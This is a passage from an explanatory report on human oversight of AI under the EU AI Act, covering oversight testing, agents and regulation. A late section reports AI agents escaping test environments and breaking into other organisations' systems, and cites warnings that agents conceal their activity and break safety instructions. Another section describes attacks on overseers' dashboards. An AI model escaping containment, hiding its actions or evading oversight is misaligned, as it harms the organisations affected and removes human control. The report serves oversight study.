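| Information detection | Can the officer notice it? | The warning is in small print on the fourth tab |
| Information interpretation | Does the officer understand it correctly? | The officer reads a 14% estimate as proof that the translator will default |
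| Oversight capability | Is the officer able to act? | Only a manager may approve the loan |
| Intervention feasibility | Is the intervention practical here? | An override takes 25 minutes and the target is 12 |

Distinguishing these failures helps because they need different remedies. More training would not help an officer whose screen lacks the necessary information, and a better screen would not help one who has no authority.

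*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier research. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of the effects of their interventions, the power to influence it, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The first two largely overlap with the table. Self-control can fail when an overseer is tired or threatened. Intentions can fail in ordinary office work too. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on speed may confirm a score they know is wrong.

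*Keeping an Eye on AI* also distinguishes three goals, from easiest to hardest. The first is a handover, in which a person takes over safely when the system fails. The second is detecting errors. The third is synergy, in which people and the system together do better than either would alone. A bank should choose its goal before testing, because officers who correct many errors could pass a test of error detection but fail a test of synergy if they also override too many correct recommendations.

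The framework includes a template for documenting who monitors what, how they decide and what they can do. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Completing the template can therefore expose a design mistake, but not how many errors people will catch.

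### Checklists or experiments?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist might verify that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been adequately trained and told about the tendency to trust AI too much. In an experiment, overseers would instead work with the system for a set time while testers record whether they notice and correct bad outputs.

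Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat. But a bank could tick all three boxes even if its officers missed nine out of ten errors. A longer list might not solve the problem, because there is no obvious limit to what it could include, from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they take time and need people who know how to design and interpret them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for example after each software update or staff change.

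The paper suggests combining checklists and experiments, with an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. This seems sensible, but high-risk systems probably need experiments more often than that, because a checklist may give a clear answer and still leave the detection rate unknown.

The paper warns that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any oversight arrangement after the event as the best possible one. Small companies may also avoid a useful system if they cannot tell whether their oversight would be lawful.

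### A test with planted errors

Suppose a bank wants to know how well its loan officers catch wrongly recommended refusals. It could plant known errors in a test copy of their queue:

1. **Choose the errors.** The bank takes them from the provider's risk analysis, such as debts that the system counts twice. It also decides in advance what result would be good enough.
2. **Build the queue.** Two senior lenders separately examine old applications and keep those where both agree with the recommended refusal. The bank then alters some of the files so that refusal becomes the wrong answer, and makes sure that an officer could discover this from the file.
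3. **Imitate a normal day.** The officers use their usual screen and have their usual 12 minutes per file. They know that it is a test, but not which files contain planted errors or how many there are.
4. **Count corrections and false overrides.** The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the officers correct. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that they change. An officer who notices an error but confirms the refusal has not corrected it.

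The bank needs both rates because an officer who approved every applicant would correct every planted error.

It also needs enough files. If the true rate is about *p*, the number of cases *n* that gives a margin of error *m* at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

The bank does not know the detection rate in advance, so it should plan for 50%, where the estimate is least certain. A margin of error of ten percentage points then requires about 100 planted errors, and a margin of five points requires almost 400. For a false override rate of around 2%, a margin of one point requires about 750 correct recommendations.

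The next table shows what the bank would learn if its officers corrected 60% of the planted errors:

| Planted errors | Corrected | Plausible range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

With 20 errors, the bank could not tell whether its officers miss most errors or catch three-quarters of them. About 100 errors is a reasonable minimum. To get separate results for several kinds of error, the bank needs about 100 of each.

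Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, since people may search harder if they keep finding mistakes. If 5% of the system's recommended refusals are wrong, a test with 100 planted errors needs 1,900 correct recommendations. At 12 minutes per file and €40 an hour, this test would take 400 hours and cost €16,000. Using only 750 correct recommendations would lower the cost to €6,800, but might make the officers look more alert than they normally are.

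Suppose the officers in the larger test correct 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly change 38 of the 1,900 correct recommendations. Their review leaves 78 wrong results instead of 100. At a 5% error rate, review reduces errors only if officers are more than 19 times as likely to correct an error as to change a correct recommendation, and these officers are 30 times as likely. But the true detection rate could be as low as 50%, and the true false override rate as high as 2.7%. In the unlikely case that both were true, the ratio would be about 18 and the review would add slightly more errors than it removed.

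These ranges assume that each file is an independent test, but one careless officer may miss many errors. The bank should therefore divide the files among as many officers as it can. Even if ten officers each see ten errors, a fairly small correlation of 0.05 between results from the same officer would make the 100 errors only as informative as 69 independent ones. The bank should also avoid ranking individual officers, because one who catches six errors out of ten could have a true detection rate between 31% and 83%.

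Officers may miss errors because the errors are hard to find, so a low detection rate does not prove automation bias. To check, the bank could give the same files to a comparable group of officers without the system's recommendation. If this group decides 80 of the 100 altered files correctly and the first group decides 60 correctly, the recommendation is probably misleading people. The bank would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large with about 80 altered files per group, if the files count as independent tests.

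Discrimination is harder to plant than a double-counted debt because each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and the problem may appear only when someone compares the results for hundreds of applicants. The bank would need a different test, in which officers look at overall results and decide whether something is wrong.

A small employer that ranks 300 applicants a year cannot run a test with 2,000 files. The provider could run one for all its customers, using people similar to their staff, although the results would apply less well to a workplace with a heavier workload. Any test covers only errors that somebody thought of, and officers may try harder when they know that the bank is testing them. After launch, the bank could avoid planting errors in live cases by asking other lenders to decide a random sample of finished cases again without seeing the scores.

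### Attacks on the overseer's tools

A well-trained officer can still fail if someone has tampered with what the screen shows. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target. For example, a criminal who wants a bank to approve fraudulent loans could attack the software that warns loan officers about fraud, instead of the credit-scoring system.

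Their method treats oversight as an IT application. They map how information moves between the AI system, its users, the overseers, the overseers' software, managers and outside advisers. They then look for threats where information passes between parties with different powers. For example, an attacker might impersonate someone, alter data or block a service.

Attackers can target each of the four conditions for effective oversight. False data on a dashboard would deprive overseers of knowledge, and a blocked connection would stop their commands from reaching the system. A threat could take away their control over their own actions, and a bribe could change their intentions. Encryption and intrusion detection software help against the technical attacks. Simulated attacks, staff training and independent audits can reveal other weaknesses, including human ones.

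A test mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs would be dangerous if an attacker could switch it on during normal use. This is another reason to follow AESIA's advice and make the mode available only in a test environment.

### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants name their clients. It also wanted public access to meeting minutes.

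The objection matters for human oversight because some choices are not purely technical. A software company and a trade union might both support a clause on overloaded overseers but disagree about whether 30 files an hour is too many. Providers also have a financial reason to prefer a checklist to an experiment that could show their system is hard to oversee.

The Commission replied that it is reasonable for industry to take an active part, because standards need technical expertise and companies are their main users. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Trade union, consumer, environmental and small business organisations use EU funding to follow the work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

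The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. Counting experts does not show who writes most of the text, and "independent" experts could include consultants with industry clients. Outsiders cannot check, because even the committee's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The European Commission (2025) had told the group that anyone interested could ask to take part through their national standards body. That option helps a company with paid staff more than a small charity. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the work make it hard for civil society organisations to take part.

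There was also a legal dispute about secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to them. The Commission argued that this does not extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to documents such as agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

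Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, as summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work, but encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so its outcome does not show that JTC 21 is balanced.

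Outsiders can object to a draft during the public enquiry, but national bodies cast the votes. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith reports that countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the quality management standard, and that organisations with partner or liaison status could also comment.

A shortcut adopted in October 2025 may make those comments less effective. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft is positive, the standards bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The announcement does not name the six drafts. If the human oversight draft is among them, providers could rely on the first edition before anyone has dealt with the objections to it.

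## What if the system is too fast or too large to follow?

A test with planted errors assumes that someone opens every file and has time to read it. Some systems act before a person can react, and others produce more decisions than any staff could read. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of every high-risk system it covers, with no exception for either kind.

### When the system acts first

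Suppose an electricity company uses an AI system that disconnects a power line within a tenth of a second of detecting a fault, to stop the fault from spreading. The system is a safety component in electricity supply and therefore high-risk. An engineer who needs five seconds to read an alert can neither approve nor veto the disconnection.

The engineer can still reconnect the line, and that may be enough. Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as alternatives, and reversing it helps if the harm builds up slowly. Most homes can do without power for two minutes, but reversing an output doesn't help if a robot arm has already crushed someone's hand. The speed of the system therefore matters less than whether someone can correct the output before the harm occurs.

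Fast systems can also cause damage together that none of them would cause alone. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, mentions a case in which interacting algorithms temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned. A person watching only one of those algorithms might have seen nothing wrong. The AI Act does not list trading as a high-risk use, but EU financial law requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. It also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

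### When there are too many decisions

Suppose a recruitment platform scores 100,000 applications a day and wants a person to spend two minutes on each:

100,000 × 2 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 3,333 hours, and 3,333 ÷ 8 ≈ 417 eight-hour shifts

The platform would need 417 reviewers every day, before allowing for breaks or illness. At €40 an hour, they would cost about €133,000 a day. With 17 reviewers, the platform could still claim that a human looks at every application, but reviewers would have only about five seconds for each one.

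The law does not let deployers of remote biometric identification systems keep up by reviewing less, unless an exemption applies. If a face recognition system produces 1,000 matches a day and two people each spend two minutes on every match, the checks take about 67 hours of staff time. An authority without enough staff for this has to search less often, accept only closer matches or leave some matches unused.

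### When one person watches many robots

Suppose each robot in a warehouse raises two alerts an hour, and the supervisor needs three minutes on average to deal with one. Five robots create 30 minutes of work per hour, so it may seem that the supervisor could always respond at once. But alerts come at irregular times, and some arrive while the supervisor is busy with another. The standard formula for the average wait in such a queue is:

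average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of the supervisor's time spent on alerts. With five robots, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 minutes. With eight robots, *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 12 minutes. The wait grows quickly because the supervisor can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new alerts, which falls from 30 minutes an hour to 12.

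| Robots | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.3 minutes | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

A company that wants to answer 95% of alerts within ten minutes could therefore give this supervisor only three robots. The supervisor would be idle for 70% of the shift, and a manager who saw that on the timesheet might be tempted to add more robots.

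The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, and that handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few long. If every alert took exactly three minutes, the average waits would be half as long. Waits would be longer if alerts came in clusters. For example, if a network failure stopped all eight robots at once, the last one would wait 21 minutes.

The formula also assumes that robots keep raising alerts while earlier alerts wait. If each robot instead stops until the supervisor has dealt with its alert, the average wait with eight robots is only about three minutes, but roughly one robot in six is standing still at any time. Alerts would wait about five minutes on average if two supervisors looked after 16 robots together, compared with 12 minutes if each looked after eight alone.

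The Machinery Regulation sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor, so a manufacturer or employer would have to do this calculation itself. The same calculation applies to remote operators of driverless taxis.

### When an agent takes hundreds of steps

An AI agent pursues a goal, such as settling a benefit claim, over many steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several features that distinguish agents from other AI: they break a goal into smaller tasks, use external tools such as databases and web browsers, and carry out intermediate steps without needing a person to approve each one.

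Small error rates add up over a long chain of actions. If an agent takes 200 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Many of these errors would be harmless, and the agent might correct some itself. But a caseworker who sees only the final letter may not notice that at step 37 the agent used the income of another person with the same name.

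Approving every action at 20 seconds each would take 67 minutes, which could be longer than handling the claim by hand. It may be better to require approval only before actions that are hard to undo. If the agent must stop before it ends a payment, sends a letter or reports suspected fraud, a caseworker could spend five minutes on each and finish in 15 minutes. The agent would have to present the evidence for each action so that the caseworker doesn't have to work back through all its earlier steps.

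Some problems appear only when steps are considered together. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* gives the example of two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, but the organisation has broken the law if information from the documents reaches the traders. A person who approves the two actions separately would miss the breach, and a log that records only the actions would not reveal it later.

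An ordinary log also cannot prove that a human could have intervened, because it records that the agent acted but not whether anyone had the authority and enough time to stop it then. Jeroen Janssen, who wrote the report, plans to test whether experts answer such questions better with more detailed records, but has not published results. He also doubts that periodic audits are enough on their own, because an agent keeps finding new ways to do its work between audits.

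### Alternatives to reviewing everything live

The simplest alternative is to limit in advance what the system can do. A benefits agent might read files and draft letters but have no access to the payment system. Such a limit works at any speed and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. However, it covers only dangers that somebody foresaw, and an agent allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

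An automatic safe stop gives people time to investigate by halting the system when something unexpected happens, such as a robot losing its connection or a platform's rejection rate doubling within an hour. It is less useful where stopping is itself harmful, as with a system that pays out benefits. Frequent stops also fill the supervisor's queue.

Sampling can reveal faults in systems that make many decisions. Suppose a fault affects one in every 1,000 of the platform's applications, or 100 a day. A random sample of 1,000 applications has a 63% chance of including at least one affected application, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Reviewing 3,000 applications at two minutes each takes 100 hours, or 12 to 13 shifts. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, and the larger sample would include only about three of the 100 people affected.

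Alerts can direct people to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 1% of the platform's 100,000 scores are wrong, and a warning system flags 90% of these errors and 5% of the correct scores. It flags 900 wrong scores and 4,950 correct ones. Reviewing the flagged scores takes 195 hours, or about 24 shifts instead of the 417 needed to review all 100,000. But only 15% of the flagged scores are wrong, so reviewers may get used to dismissing the alerts, and the other 100 errors never reach a person. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

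A second AI system could help the overseer by reading all 200 of an agent's actions and summarising the important ones. This may be the only way to follow a very large number of agents in detail. But the overseer may trust the summary too much, as people in experiments have often trusted wrong advice. The two systems may also make the same mistakes if they use the same model. The agent may also be hard for any monitor to read. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, warns in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that agents are getting better at finding loopholes and hiding their activity.

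Each of these measures can cover part of Article 14, but none covers all of it:

| Measure | What it can contribute | What it cannot satisfy by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A built-in measure that reduces risk | Monitoring and overriding outputs within the limits |
| Automatic safe stop | Halting in a safe state | A person's own power to interrupt the system |
| Sampling | Detecting faults and unexpected patterns | Overriding or reversing outputs that nobody sampled |
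| Alerts | Noticing anomalies, sometimes in time to intervene | Correcting errors that trigger no alert |
| AI that helps the overseer | Understanding the system and interpreting its outputs | Oversight by natural persons; awareness of automation bias |

A combination of measures has a better chance. The recruitment platform could prevent its software from sending rejections, have staff review flagged scores and a random sample, and give them a working stop button. Staff would also need a way to open any application and override its score, even if they rarely use it.

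The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause for cases where intervening in real time is technically infeasible. The clause suggests that the drafters expect some systems of this kind to reach the market with other safeguards, but it does not settle whether a court would accept those safeguards as effective oversight.

### When is an AI agent high-risk?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. An agent is typically an AI system built on at least one general-purpose model, a model that can perform many different tasks.

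An agent is therefore high-risk on the same grounds as any other system. An agent that shortlists job applicants is high-risk even if it takes only two steps, while one that books business trips is not, even if it takes 500. Autonomy does not determine the classification, but Article 14 calls for stronger oversight of high-risk agents that are more autonomous. Some other rules apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. For example, agents must not manipulate people in harmful ways, and since August 2026 those that interact with people have had to meet transparency rules.

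The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system. If one agent collects a benefit claimant's documents, another estimates their income and a third drafts the decision, the provider could not exempt the first as a filing tool, because its output feeds into the assessment. An agent that only books the claimant's appointment could stay outside the high-risk class if it is genuinely separable and does not influence the examination of the case.

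That distinction is easiest to apply when the provider has fixed the sequence of steps. An agent that chooses its own tools might use the appointment calendar to infer that a claimant is often away from home, and the otherwise harmless calendar would then affect the decision. The provider may have to block such uses to keep the calendar out of the high-risk class.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said in June that the AI Act did not need updating for AI agents because it is technology-neutral (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026). Axios adds that the law could still fall behind what agents can do. In its own explanation, the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. It must also review the list of high-risk uses every year.

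### Why general-purpose models have separate duties

Article 14 is hard to apply to a model that has no particular use. A provider can design a credit-scoring screen around what a loan officer needs to know, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know whether customers will use it to assess loans, write poems or control a robot. The Act therefore leaves oversight of a particular use to the provider and deployer of the high-risk system. Model developers have different duties, including documenting the model and giving information to companies that build systems with it.

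Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk partly because of its autonomy or its ability to use tools. The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 14 first applies. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

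A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Its safety chapter covers models' autonomous capabilities and their use in agents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The code requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

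"Risk oversight" in the code means supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a board committee, not watching what an agent does for a customer. A developer could fully comply with the code even if a bank using an agent built on its model had nobody able to stop that agent. From December 2027, the credit system's provider and the bank will be responsible for preventing this.

### Agents that left their test environments

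In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The UN panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is close to the opposite of what Article 14 requires. It found that the developers in the OpenAI case had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring.

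OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg article cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

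The companies may not have broken the AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether a test remains exempt when the agent leaves the laboratory without anyone planning it.

The Commission told the news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

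Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that case-by-case assessment does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover these incidents. The Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell thinks the Act is already insufficient for the most advanced models. He also thinks fines are the strongest sanction available, but this seems to be wrong, because Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

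Under the Commission's reading, the duties for powerful models would apply earlier, but Article 14 would still not apply to a laboratory test. The incidents show why a stop button is not enough for an agent that can reach other computers. Someone has to notice that the agent has left its environment, and stopping it does not undo what it has already done elsewhere.

### Should such systems be used at all?

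One position is that nobody should use a high-risk system if people cannot oversee it effectively. Article 14(1) supports this view because it requires that systems allow effective oversight and makes no exception for those that are too fast or too large. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly when it excluded self-learning systems from the screening of airline passengers. The argument is strongest where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as wrongly deporting someone or using force against them.

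A strict version of this position could keep automatic emergency braking off the road because no driver can correct it in time, even if it saves many lives. It also treats human review as the most important safeguard, although experiments show that reviewers often miss errors and sometimes add new ones.

The other position is that people should oversee the whole system rather than single outputs. They would decide what the system may do, watch its results across many cases, investigate incidents and redesign it when necessary. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, calls for "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and everything around it. She points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but warns that these methods may not be enough for more capable agents.

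Moving oversight to the whole system would suit the recruitment platform, since a repeated fault is easier to see in 3,000 results than in one. But it could hide unusual mistakes. If the system misreads one applicant's foreign diploma, the overall figures will look normal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore keeps correction of single outputs as one of several layers of oversight. One of the open questions it lists is what to do when effective human oversight is impossible.

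The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by two groups that advise the Commission on science and ethics, takes a middle position. It would let lower-risk uses develop faster but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The statement is advisory and does not change Article 14's requirements.

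The two positions are easier to reconcile if speed and volume are treated as separate problems. A provider often cannot slow down emergency braking without making it useless, so it has to rely mostly on limits and testing. The recruitment platform, however, chose to process 100,000 applications a day with a small staff. It could have people decide all the rejections in a smaller pool, or accept fewer applications. If it prefers to monitor overall results, it should at least be able to find the people affected by a fault and reopen their cases, because improving the model later does not help a wrongly rejected applicant if the job has already been filled.
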